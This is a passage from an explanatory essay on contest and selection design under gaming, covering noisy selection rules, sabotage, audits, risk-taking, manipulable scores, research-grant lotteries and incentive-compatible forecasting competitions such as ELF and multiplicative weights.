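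A selector who must pick one candidate can't split the prize this way, but might be able to pay the runner-up. Single prizes are also risky when the selector doesn't know how the noise is distributed. In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2026) calculate how much effort a selector could lose, under the worst possible noise, by offering a single prize instead of the safest set of prizes. For quadratic costs, the loss is at most 35.5% with four contestants but could reach 98.9% with ten.

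Letina, Liu and Netzer, in *Optimal Contest Design*, let the organizer choose both the prizes and the rule for awarding them. The best contests have prizes that are as equal as possible and a rule of intermediate sharpness. If the organizer can observe effort fairly accurately, an all-pay auction with a cap on effort is optimal.

### Unequal proposers

When one proposer has a clear advantage, a sharp rule can make the weaker one give up and the stronger one try less hard. Suppose that in a Tullock contest with a prize of 1, effort costs one proposer 1 per unit and the other 3. Total effort is 0.25 at r = 1 and peaks at about 0.27 at r = 1.25. Under the hard rule it is only 0.22, because the weaker proposer makes no effort two-thirds of the time. If the proposers were equal, total effort would keep rising until r = 2. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* cites Wang (2010), who found more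 generally that the more unequal two players are, the more noise it takes to maximize their total effort.

Even here, a selector who wants only the best single candidate has little reason to soften the rule. Under the hard rule, the winner's effort averages 0.19 and the stronger proposer wins 83% of the time. At r = 1.25, these figures fall to 0.17 and 80%.

In a numerical example with many contestants, Morgan and colleagues show that some noise is best when abilities are nearly equal or very unequal, but perfect accuracy is best when inequality is moderate. With moderate inequality, the people who drop out would have contributed little anyway, while with great inequality, some noise stops the ablest from relaxing. They suggest that the Dutch system of admitting students by a lottery weighted by exam grades may have made pupils at both ends of the ability range study harder. Beltrametti and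 Cardullo (2024), in *Hope, Noise, and the Efficiency of Perfect Meritocracy*, likewise model promotions in which some luck keeps less productive workers trying.

These results depend on the model. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) finds no robust theoretical foundation for the idea that inequality between contestants discourages effort in single-round contests. In one class of widely used models, inequality can either lower or raise total effort. A selector would need to know quite a lot about the proposers before softening a rule to encourage the weaker ones.

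### Sabotage

In a contest, lowering a rival's score can be as useful as raising one's own. A worker might withhold information from a colleague, and an applicant might write an unfair review of a competing proposal. Edward Lazear analysed this problem in 1989. According to Morgan and colleagues, he argued that firms should offer weaker incentives when cooperation among workers matters.

With two proposers, each one's chance of winning depends only on the difference between their scores. Lowering the rival's score by a point therefore helps as much as raising one's own by a point, so noise weakens both incentives equally. This matches the earlier model, where sharpness left the ratio of gaming to effort unchanged.

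When there are more than two proposers, honest improvement helps a proposer against every rival, while sabotage helps only against its target. Under softmax, a small amount of sabotage by proposer $i$ against proposer $j$ is worth $p_j/(1-p_i)$ times as much to $i$ as the same amount of honest improvement, where $p_i$ is the probability that $i$ is selected. If all $n$ proposers are equal, this ratio is $1/(n-1)$ at any sharpness, so with ten proposers it takes nine times as much sabotage to match a small honest improvement.

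The ratio does depend on sharpness when some rivals are more dangerous than others. The table uses the same three drafts, scoring 2, 1 and 0, but each now has a different author. It shows how much a small change in score affects the leading author's chance of winning, in percentage points per point of score.

| Sharpness | Improving one's own draft | Sabotaging the runner-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
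| β = 0.5 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 0.62 |
| β = 1 | 22.3 | 16.3 | 0.73 |
| β = 2 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 0.88 |
| β = 4 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.98 |

Under a sharp rule, the leader's only serious threat is the runner-up, so sabotaging that one rival helps the leader almost as much as improving. A softer rule also gives the last-place draft a chance, which sabotaging the runner-up doesn't reduce. Softening the rule from β = 2 to β = 1 barely changes the value of honest improvement but cuts the value of sabotage by a fifth. This modest advantage of softer selection disappears if the leader can sabotage every rival at once.

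### Cheating with a chance of detection

As in the earlier model, noise doesn't prevent gaming that has no downside for the player. Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher describe a two-player game of this kind, in which both players cheat.

Audits can deter cheating because a cheater who is caught loses the prize. Suppose two equal proposers compete for a prize of 1, cheating adds one point, and an audit always detects it. Against an honest rival, an honest proposer wins half the time. A cheater who isn't audited wins with probability $\sigma(\beta)$, and one who is audited loses the prize and pays any fine. The table gives the audit rate needed to make honesty the better choice.

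| Rule | No fine | Fine equal to the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the top | 50% | 25% |
| Softmax, β = 2 | 43% | 20% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 32% | 13% |
| Softmax, β = 0.5 | 20% | 8% |

A softer rule makes audits more effective because it shrinks the gain from cheating but not the loss from disqualification. An honest proposer still has an even chance of the prize, which a cheater risks losing. If the selector audits 35% of the time and imposes no fine, softening the rule from β = 2 to β = 1 would stop the cheating. It would also halve honest effort if the marginal cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, so the selector has to weigh that loss against the cost of more frequent audits.

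Proposers may also choose how much to cheat, as in economist Scott Gilpatric's model, which combines cheating with effort. The risk of disqualification then works like the constant cost per gamed point described earlier. If each gamed point adds 20 percentage points to that risk, and the fine equals the prize, an evenly matched proposer starts to cheat only when β exceeds 1.2. Honest effort has no such threshold if the first small improvement takes almost no work.

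Stowe and Gilpatric (2010), in *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank-Order Tournaments*, find that when one proposer is ahead, the leader has more incentive to cheat if audits are rare, and the trailing proposer has more if audits are frequent. This is partly because of what each expects the other to do. Suppose the leader is one point ahead and cheating adds one point. If audits are rare, each expects the other to cheat, so the leader has to cheat to keep the lead. At β = 2, cheating raises the leader's chance of winning from 50% to 88%, but it raises the trailing proposer's chance by only 10 percentage points when the leader also cheats.

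If audits are frequent and each player expects the other to be honest, the positions reverse and the trailing player has the stronger incentive to cheat. The trailing player gains 38 points by drawing level, while the leader gains 10 by moving further ahead. The trailing player also has less to lose from disqualification. A softer rule (β = 0.5) cuts the trailing player's gain to 12 points and raises the leader's to 11, which makes their incentives nearly equal.

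Stowe and Gilpatric also compare ways of auditing. When there isn't enough money to deter all cheating, auditing both players together some of the time works better than auditing each independently at the same rate. Auditing the leader less often than the trailing player can deter all cheating at a lower cost than auditing both equally. Unlike softening the selection rule, neither change affects the incentive for honest effort.

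Cheating can also affect how hard people work. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems* (2025) models a Tullock contest in which each proposer first decides whether to cheat and then chooses how hard to work. Both work hardest when both cheat or neither does, because the contest is then even. For instance, if r = 1, the prize is 1, and cheating doubles the weight of each unit of effort, each proposer's effort falls from 0.25 to 0.22 when only one cheats.

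Weaker incentives can even increase cheating. *Cheating in Contests* (Mohan and Hazari, 2016) studies doping by athletes in a Tullock contest and considers two remedies, more monitoring and a smaller prize. When drugs can substitute for training, these measures may increase doping and may also reduce honest training. Deciding some contests by a uniform lottery has the same effect on incentives as a smaller prize, so adding a lottery could also increase cheating and reduce honest effort.

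### Choosing risk

A proposer can also gamble by choosing an approach with the same average score but a wider range of possible scores. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, adds this choice to Lazear and Rosen's model and finds that contestants take too much risk and make little effort. When luck plays a larger part, effort matters less, so two equal rivals can both work less and still have an even chance of winning. To fix this, Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the most moderate output instead of the highest.

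Overconfidence may weaken the effect. According to *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), players who wrongly believe they are ahead can take less risk than rational ones, because a favourite does not want luck to decide the result.

A trailing proposer has a more direct reason to gamble. Suppose one proposer expects to score two points less than the other. Both scores have a standard deviation of 1, but the trailing proposer can raise its own standard deviation to 2. The table compares picking the higher score with picking the higher score after adding normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 2, to each.

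| For the trailing proposer | No added noise | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if cautious | 7.9% | 26.4% |
| Chance of winning after gambling | 18.6% | 29.0% |
| Gain from gambling, in percentage points | 10.7 | 2.6 |
| Gain per point from a small honest improvement | 10.4 | 10.3 |

The added noise removes three-quarters of the gain from gambling and leaves the gain from honest improvement almost unchanged. When selection is already noisy, the proposer's own gamble adds little to the total noise. Of the three kinds of gaming, gambling is the one that softer selection most clearly discourages more than it discourages honest effort. But the drawback is large in this example, since a cautious leader's chance of winning falls from 92% to 74%. If gambling has no downside for the trailing proposer, they will still do it for the remaining gain of 2.6 points.

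For two equal proposers, noise reduces the incentive to take risks by more than it reduces effort. Suppose both can choose a standard deviation of 1 or 2 before they choose their effort, with a prize of 1 and an effort cost of $x^2/2$. If one proposer takes the riskier option, the other saves 0.0060 in effort costs by taking it too. The same added noise reduces this saving by 81% and reduces effort at the higher risk level by 29%.

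Kim and colleagues consider a contest in which the selector takes the highest output and proposers can add any noise that doesn't change their average output or make output negative. If two proposers have the same prize and costs, each puts in an effort of 0.71 and gambles so that output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.41. Without gambling, their average effort under the same hard rule would be 0.94.

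Whether this kind of gamble counts as gaming depends on whether it changes the quality of the output or only its score. In an architectural competition, an unusual design may turn out to be excellent, and a selector who picks the best design benefits from the variety. The winning output then averages 0.94, compared with an average effort of 0.71. If the gamble affects only the score, as when an applicant makes a claim that reviewers might love or hate, the winner's quality is still 0.71. Extreme forecasts, which can win a tournament by luck, are also gambles that affect only the score.

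### What experiments have varied

The experimental evidence mostly concerns audits and prizes. Stowe and Gilpatric cite a 2008 experiment by Evans and colleagues in which contestants responded more to changes in the probability of an audit than in the penalty. Both are deterrents in the table of audit rates, and this result suggests that a selector with a limited budget should spend it on more frequent audits. They also cite Nagin and colleagues (2002), who found that a significant portion of telemarketers, but not all, adjusted their cheating to the expected penalty. Those workers earned piece rates, though, so they weren't competing for a prize.

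Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on risk by Ke and colleagues (2021) in which contestants controlled only the spread of their output, not their effort. Making the prizes more unequal made the contestants' output more dispersed.

Experiments that change prizes provide indirect evidence about noise. In Lazear and Rosen's formula, halving the prize gap has the same effect on effort as halving the density of near ties. But for the trailing gambler, halving the prize would halve the value of both gambling and honest improvement, while noise cut the value of gambling by three-quarters and barely changed the value of honest improvement. An experiment with smaller prizes could therefore miss the main theoretical advantage of noisy selection.

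## When should a selector commit to using a gameable score less?

A selector should commit to using a score less when candidates differ in how well they can inflate it, or when the selector cares about the resources they use to inflate it. The commitment has to be binding, because after seeing the scores, the selector will want to make full use of them. Contest theory is mostly about how a rule changes effort, but here the selector mainly wants to find out who is good.

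### Why less weight can give more accuracy

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give each applicant two hidden traits. One is the natural score η, which the applicant would get without gaming and which the selector wants to know. The other is gaming ability γ. The selector sets an award, such as the size of a scholarship, that rises by $b$ for each point of the observed score $x$. Applicants respond by inflating their scores:

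$$x = \eta + m b \gamma$$

where $m$ is how easy the score is to manipulate. (They write the weight $b$ as β, but it is not the β of the softmax rule.) If everyone had the same gaming ability, the selector could subtract the same inflation from every score. When gaming ability varies, a high score can come from either trait, and a larger weight makes the two harder to tell apart.

Suppose the two traits are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and $m = 1$. If the selector corrects for average inflation, the mean squared gap between the award and the natural score is

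$$(1-b)^2 + b^4$$

The first term is the error from using the score too little, and the second is the error from inflation that reaches the awards.

| Weight on the score | How the selector arrives at it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 1 | Assumes nobody will game | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Re-estimates the weight until it fits the scores it produces | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.29 |

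When applicants expect a weight of $b$, the best weight for the resulting scores is $1/(1+b^2)$, and the two are equal at 0.68. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 has almost no effect on how well the selector uses the scores, because 0.68 is already the best fit, but it reduces inflation, which makes the scores more informative.

Most of the improvement in this example comes from recognizing that people game the score. Committing to a lower weight reduces the remaining error by only about 9%. When the two traits are uncorrelated, the best weight is always at least 79% of the re-estimated weight, so the theory supports a modest discount.

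A selector who takes the top score from a single list can't apply this discount directly, because multiplying every score by 0.59 leaves the order unchanged. They can instead rely on the score less by using a less sharp selection rule or by giving more weight to other information. For example, Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should shift weight from a borrower's current use of credit to the length of their credit history, if the length is harder to manipulate.

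The advice can reverse if gaming ability is valuable in itself. A student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses. In the example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the selector wants, the best weight is higher than the re-estimated one. The best weight may also be higher if the selector benefits directly from the effort candidates put into raising their scores.

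### The temptation once the scores are in

When the selector commits to a weight of 0.59, applicants inflate their scores less, and the best weight for those scores is 0.74. Switching to that weight would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26. But applicants who expect a switch will inflate more, and if the selector keeps adjusting, the weight ends up at 0.68 and the error at 0.32. The selector therefore gains from the commitment only if applicants believe it.

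Frankel and Kartik argue that a large search engine can benefit from committing to use a gameable score less, because websites adapt to its particular rules. A single college among many has much less to gain. Students prepare for a test that all the colleges use, so a college that discounts the test makes its own admissions less accurate and barely changes how students prepare. A commitment to discount the test would then require an agreement between colleges or a government rule.

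Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, find the same problem with randomized acceptance. In one example, half the applicants are qualified and score 2, and half are unqualified and score 1. Raising a score from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. If the selector accepts only those who score 2, all the unqualified applicants inflate their scores, and the selector is right about only 50% of applicants. If it instead accepts everyone who scores 2 and half of those who score 1, the gain from inflating a score only equals the cost. No one does it, and the selector is right about 75% of applicants.

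How much this helps depends on the cost of gaming. If inflating the score cost only a tenth of the value of acceptance, the selector would have to accept 90% of those who score 1, and accuracy would be 55%.

A hard rule is sometimes just as accurate if the selector can raise the cut-off. In another example from the same paper, scores run from 1 to 100, applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 50, and each inflated point costs a third of the value of acceptance. A cut-off of 52 admits exactly the qualified applicants, but those at 50 and 51 have to inflate their scores to reach it. If the chance of acceptance instead rises by a third per point, from zero at 48 to certainty at 51, nobody inflates their score, but the selector sometimes accepts applicants at 49 and rejects applicants at 50. If a wrong decision counts as much as the value of acceptance, the total loss from mistakes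 and gaming is a third lower than under the hard cut-off.

Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of gaming costs, some rule that nobody games achieves the highest possible value of accuracy minus what qualified applicants spend on gaming. They also prove that whenever a randomized rule is more accurate than every hard rule, the selector has a reason to abandon it after seeing the scores. In the two-score example, once everyone has reported honestly, accepting only those who score 2 would be right every time.

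Their remedy is to make the score noisy before the selector sees it. Suppose qualified applicants always pass an exam, while unqualified ones pass half the time unless they cheat. A selector who accepts everyone who passes is right 75% of the time, and unqualified applicants again have no net gain from cheating. This has the same effect as the randomized rule, but the selector has no accurate scores to go back to. Adding random noise after seeing the scores, as softmax does, doesn't provide this protection.

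### When gaming wastes effort but doesn't hide quality

Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study applicants who must all spend the same amount to inflate their scores by one point. Better applicants still get higher scores, so a selector who cares only about picking the best has no reason to soften the rule. Li and Qiu's selector also cares about how much applicants spend on inflating their scores.

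Suppose two applicants compete for one grant worth 1. Quality lies between 0 and 1, with higher values more common (the chance of a quality below θ is θ²), and inflating a score by 0.1 costs 0.1. If the higher score always wins, applicants whose quality is above 0.5 inflate their scores. The winner's quality averages 0.80, and the two applicants together spend 0.146 on inflation on average.

The selector could instead hold a weighted draw whenever both applicants' quality is between 0.25 and about 0.94. The better applicant is still more likely to win, but not by enough to make inflating a score worthwhile in that range. By Li and Qiu's formulas, combined spending falls to 0.035, while the winner's average quality falls only to 0.785. Applicants above that range also spend less, because their closest rivals have stopped inflating their scores.

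Li and Qiu prove that, for each range of quality, the best rule either ranks applicants fully and does nothing to reduce gaming, or randomizes just enough to stop gaming altogether. This result depends on their assumption that every inflated point is equally hard to add. In the earlier quadratic model, applicants always benefit from a little gaming.

When many applicants compete for one grant, the best rule ranks almost everyone but randomizes among a few near the top. These applicants are almost equally good, so the draw loses little quality, but under a full ranking they would put a lot of effort into beating each other. *Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests* (2024) finds that a selector can best balance choosing well with limiting applicants' effort by adjusting a single setting, the contest's randomness.

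### Coarse classes with a draw inside each

Some countries fill college places by ranking students on a national exam. In *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025) study what would happen if students within a range of ranks received the same grade, and a lottery divided among them the places their group would have received anyway. They look for changes that leave no student worse off on average, as judged before the lottery.

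Pooling students into a class, where places are drawn by lot, helps all of them if it helps the most able student, who gives up the most by joining the draw. Suppose the values of the places are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a full ranking, the most able student gets the best place, worth 1, but has to prepare enough to stay ahead of everyone else. If able students are common (the share with ability below $x$ is $x^2$), preparation uses up 0.67 of that value and leaves 0.33. If they are rare (the share is $\sqrt{x}$), it uses up 0.33 and leaves 0.67. A draw over all the places gives every student a place worth 0.5 on average, with no preparation. The most able student therefore prefers the draw when able rivals are common and the ranking when they are rare.

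Krishna and colleagues estimate from data on Turkish applicants that pooling the bottom 63% of scores would raise students' average welfare by 32%. Pooled students would gain because they could stop preparing, and the others would be unaffected. The estimates don't support using a lottery to choose among the top scorers, because they imply that it would leave the most able of those students worse off.

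A laboratory experiment with 602 people produced similar gains. Participants decided how much to spend on "virtual study materials" to reach admission thresholds, and pooling raised their total payoff by 18.9%, against a predicted 20%. High-ability participants' payoffs fell by 1.7%, because some chose the draw when they would have done better paying for a guaranteed place. The thresholds were fixed, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to each other.

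These results count only students' welfare, so they leave out any loss to colleges from a less accurate match. They also treat test preparation as having no value beyond the exam. The theory assumes that students agree on which colleges are best and can choose their scores exactly, although pooling still helped everyone in a simulation with random scores and retakes.

### Lotteries for research grants

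Research funders have used partial lotteries. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom make an economic case for them in *Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions* (2019). Funders want research, not proposals, so time spent writing proposals is mostly lost to science. In their model, when only a few proposals can win, the wasted effort may be worth about as much as the research the funding supports. A partial lottery reduces how much researchers gain by polishing a proposal. Gross and Bergstrom also suggest funding researchers based on their past work.

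In 2022, the British Academy began a trial that awards small research grants by lottery among proposals that meet a quality threshold. It said it aimed to reduce the work for assessors and applicants and to limit unconscious bias. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* reports that after four rounds, the share of applications from non-white researchers had risen from 25% to 35%, and their share of awards from 19% to 34%. The academy's Ken Emond suggested in SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* that the scheme attracts people who had previously ruled themselves out.

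The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education introduced a lottery before peer review. Applicants first submit an outline of at most 1,500 characters. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports a study that compared the same funding line before and after the change. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, and the researchers said that applying could take less work. But the funder introduced the short outline along with the lottery, and the outline would save work even without a draw.

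Other programs combine expert judgement with a draw in different ways. In the Austrian Science Fund's program for high-risk research, an international jury picks the fundable proposals from an anonymized shortlist, and the final decisions are partly random (Research on Research Institute, *Funding high-risk research*). The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used its draws to compare the later output of 88 researchers, some funded and some not (*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*).

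None of these results measures gaming. Applicants might be more diverse because polish counts for less, because reviewers' biases count for less, or because more people think they have a chance. To measure gaming, a funder could have independent experts check whether proposals written under a lottery contain less exaggeration than those written under a full ranking. It would also need to count the total hours spent on applications, because a lottery could attract enough additional applicants to raise the total even if each spends less time.

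### Does the pressure just move to the cut-off?

A lottery above a quality threshold gives applicants a new line to reach, which is a common objection to these schemes, but applicants at that line have less to gain than those at the cutoff of a full ranking. Suppose a funder has 25 grants for 100 applicants. Under a full ranking, moving from 26th to 25th place raises an applicant's chance of a grant from zero to 100%. If the top 50 enter a draw instead, moving from 51st to 50th raises it from zero to 50%.

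However, more applicants may be close to the new line. If scores are normally distributed, about 25% more applicants are near the new line, in the middle, than near the old one. Each has half as much to gain, so in this example a lottery with a threshold lowers the combined incentive to inflate a score slightly by about 37%. But it also gives some mid-ranked applicants a reason to game that they didn't have before.

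Li and Qiu would replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. When a funder has many grants, their best rule funds the clearly strongest applicants, rejects the clearly weakest, and randomizes among those in a band around the old cut-off, with the chance of funding rising gradually with the score. If inflating a score by one point costs a fifth of what a grant is worth, the chance of funding can rise by at most 20 percentage points for each point of score without rewarding gaming, so the band must be at least five points wide. If a point costs only a fiftieth, the band must be at least fifty points wide, and the funder gives up most of the information in the scores.

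A gradual rule also brings back the commitment problem, because it requires detailed scores that a funder may later want to use in full. If assessors record only whether a proposal passes, the funder has no ranking to use later, but the rule has a sharp cutoff again. The German foundation avoids both problems at the draw stage by holding the draw before anyone scores the proposals. Applicants can still game the review that follows, and unless the funder limits entries, they can improve their chances in the draw by submitting several outlines.

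## Why do forecasting competitions need a lottery to reward honest forecasts?

Giving the prize to the forecaster with the best score rewards exaggeration, even if the score itself rewards honesty. A lottery whose odds depend on the scores in the right way can make honesty each forecaster's best choice. However, the most accurate forecaster then wins less reliably, and the known lotteries need far more events than most real competitions have.

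### A score that rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability $y$ that an event will happen, and let $x$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The quadratic score is

$$1 - (y - x)^2$$

A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ expects to score

$$1 - p(1-p) - (y-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $y = p$. The quadratic score is therefore a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a score of 0.84 from an honest report and 0.80 from reporting 1. If an organizer paid each forecaster in proportion to their score, nobody would expect to gain by lying.

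Organizers rarely pay this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer. Netflix offered \$1,000,000 for the best predictions of how users would rate films, and the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% "superforecasters". People competing for such prizes need to beat the others, which is different from maximizing their own expected score.

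### How the top-score rule rewards exaggeration

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with one event and two forecasters. One believes the probability is 0.8, and her rival reports 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she has the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. Reporting 0.91 lowers her expected score only from 0.84 to 0.83 but quadruples her chance of the prize.

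Larger contests have the same problem. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event is 70% likely. If they all report 70%, each has a 10% chance of winning, but anyone who switches to 71% wins whenever the event happens. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, prove that when enough forecasters share the same belief, they all report either 0% or 100% in equilibrium, and the share reporting 100% approaches the true probability. Here, seven report 100% and three report 0%. Each still has a 10% chance of winning, anyone who switches to the other extreme does worse, and a moderate report never wins. The individual forecasts are then useless, although their average is still 70%.

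Real contestants do this too. In 2017 the statistician Andrew Landgraf won an annual contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict games in the US college basketball tournament. According to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, he beat more than 440 competitors. He modelled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", meaning a top-five place.

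He estimated that his honest forecast had a 15% chance of a top-five finish and his optimized submission 25%, according to *wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog post that reproduces part of his interview with Kaggle. The optimized submission used both entries the rules allowed, so some of the gain may have come from the second entry and not from distorting the forecasts.

### Why some randomness is necessary

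A competition is deterministic if the same reports and outcomes always produce the same winner. It is strictly incentive compatible if an honest report is better for a forecaster than any other report, whatever she believes about the events and her rivals. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic competition is strictly incentive compatible.

The proof works by counting. With one event and the rivals' reports held fixed, each report a forecaster could make wins in one of four ways: never, always, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. But she can report any number between 0 and 1, so among any five reports, at least two win in the same cases. If one of those two is her true belief, the other gives her the same chance of winning. With $m$ events there are $2^m$ possible combinations of outcomes and $2^{2^m}$ sets of combinations in which she could win. That number is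 still finite, so the same argument holds.

The theorem shows only that some lie is as good as the truth. A competition that always gave the prize to the same person, regardless of the forecasts, would give nobody a reason to lie or to be honest. The much stronger incentive to exaggerate in the earlier example comes from the top-score rule. A lottery avoids the counting argument because a forecaster's chance of winning can change with every small change in her report.

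### Which lotteries reward honesty

The obvious lottery, which gives each forecaster a chance of winning proportional to their score, still rewards lying. In a second example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster believes an event is 50% likely and her only rival reports 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and she is certain to win with any report below 100%. Her report therefore affects her chances only if the event happens, and in that case a higher report scores better. Reporting 80% instead of 50% raises her overall chance of winning from 71% to 74%.

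The trouble comes from dividing by the total of the scores, which depends on the outcome. Witkowski and colleagues avoid the division with a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism). With $n$ forecasters, where $R_i$ is forecaster $i$'s score between 0 and 1, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\right)$$

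Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with the difference between their score and the average of the others' scores. These chances are never negative and always add up to one. A forecaster's report affects only her own score, $R_i$, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. This is true whatever her rivals report, and even if she thinks they know more than she does.

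The table shows the earlier forecaster's own estimate of her chance of winning when she believes 80% and her rival reports 90%.

| Her report | Top score wins | Lottery proportional to score | ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 20% | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 46.9% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 80% | 40.2% | 48.5% |

Under ELF, she has a 0.505 chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 0.485 chance if she reports 1. The proportional lottery rewards her for lowering her forecast to about 72%, whereas in the example with the rival at 100% it rewarded raising the forecast.

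ELF barely distinguishes between good and bad forecasters on a single event. If the true probability is 80%, the forecaster who is exactly right wins only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no smooth rule does better if it treats forecasters alike, makes honesty strictly best and always favours the more accurate forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among a hundred wins at most 2% of the time.

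### Picking a winner over many events

More events should make it easier to identify the best forecaster. A second version of the lottery, I-ELF, uses the ELF formula to award one point for each event and gives the prize to whoever has the most points. A better chance of winning any point always improves a forecaster's chance of winning the prize, so she should be honest about every event. This reasoning requires her to believe that the events are independent, meaning that neither the outcome of one event nor the forecasts for it would change her mind about another. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%.

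That can take a very long time. Suppose one perfect forecaster competes against 99 who are always completely wrong. For each event, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of getting the point, and each of the others has a chance of just under 1%. After 500 events, she has ten points on average and each rival has about five. But there are so many rivals that, on average, more than one of them has at least eleven points.

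*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proves that I-ELF needs on the order of n log n events for n forecasters. (The paper calls it ELF, its name in a 2018 conference paper.) Witkowski and colleagues' earlier bound was on the order of n² log n. If forecasters were always honest, the top-score rule would need only on the order of log n events. Frongillo and colleagues also show that no similar rule that awards one point per event can make honest forecasting exactly optimal with fewer events than I-ELF needs.

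Guaranteeing exact honesty also seems to increase the loss of a selector who chooses repeatedly. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, study a selector who picks one of N forecasters to follow in each of T rounds. They adapt I-ELF so that forecasters do best by being honest even if they care about being chosen much later. The selector's total loss exceeds that of the best forecaster by an amount of order √(TN) log T. If everyone were honest anyway, the excess could be as low as order √(T log N). Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no rule that makes honesty exactly optimal can avoid the factor of √N, but they have not proved it.

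### A softmax rule over total scores

Frongillo and colleagues settle for nearly honest forecasts, which lets them use fewer events. Their main example is multiplicative weights, a standard machine learning method. It adds up each forecaster's quadratic scores across all events and applies the softmax rule to the totals, with the sharpness written as η instead of β.

Softmax encourages nearly honest forecasts when η is small, because a forecast for one event can change a total score by at most 1, and the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line over that range. Under ELF, the line is exactly straight, so forecasters maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their expected score. Under softmax, the line curves slightly, so the same gain in score raises the chance of winning a little more after one outcome than after the other.

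In the example where the forecaster believes 80% and her rival reports 90%, a softmax rule with η = 2 is about as responsive to scores as ELF. With an honest report, she is ahead if the event doesn't happen, and she gains slightly less from a higher score in that case than if the event happens. She therefore gives a little more weight to the case where it happens, and her best report is 80.4%.

Frongillo and colleagues prove that for any η below 1/4, any report more than 4η away from the forecaster's belief is a dominated strategy, meaning that some other report gives her a strictly better chance of winning whatever her rivals report. With η = 0.01, for instance, a forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely should report between 56% and 64%.

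Actual distortions can be much smaller than this limit. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 50% likely while many rivals all report 100%. With η = 0.1, the theorem rules out only reports below 10% or above 90%, but her best report is about 47%.

This guarantee is stronger than the earlier bounds from differential privacy, which limit how much a person can gain by lying but not how far the best lie is from the truth. If a competition held a uniform lottery 99% of the time and otherwise picked the top scorer, no lie could raise a forecaster's chance of winning by more than one percentage point. But the forecaster in the example would still do best by reporting more than 90%. Under multiplicative weights, the selector can rely on the forecasts themselves if forecasters avoid dominated strategies.

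That may be a lot to expect when the stakes are tiny. With η = 0.0025 and one rival, reporting 100% instead of an honest 80% on a single event lowers the chance of winning by about 0.0025 percentage points. Forecasters might also spend time modelling their rivals to choose the best report within the permitted range. Frongillo and colleagues suggest that a smaller η would make this less worthwhile but would require more events.

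The theorem also assumes that a forecaster would not change her belief after seeing her rivals' reports. Witkowski and colleagues show that this can matter. They describe another lottery in which honest reporting is exactly optimal under the same assumption. But if the forecaster thinks her rivals have useful information of their own, she may do best in that lottery by reporting 84.3% when she believes 80%.

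### How many events are enough?

Multiplicative weights needs on the order of log(n)/ε² events to pick a forecaster whose accuracy is within ε of the best. Accuracy is one minus the average squared distance between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. The number of events required is therefore within a constant factor of what the selector would need if everyone were honest.

The constant is large. The table applies Frongillo and colleagues' formulas to a competition that should have a 90% chance of picking a forecaster within 0.1 of the best. This target is undemanding, since a forecaster who is wrong by 0.3 on every event is within 0.1 of a perfect one.

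| Forecasters | Top score, if all are honest | Multiplicative weights | I-ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 920 | 106,000 | 26,500 |
| 100 | 1,380 | 152,000 | 410,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,840 | 198,000 | 5,290,000 |

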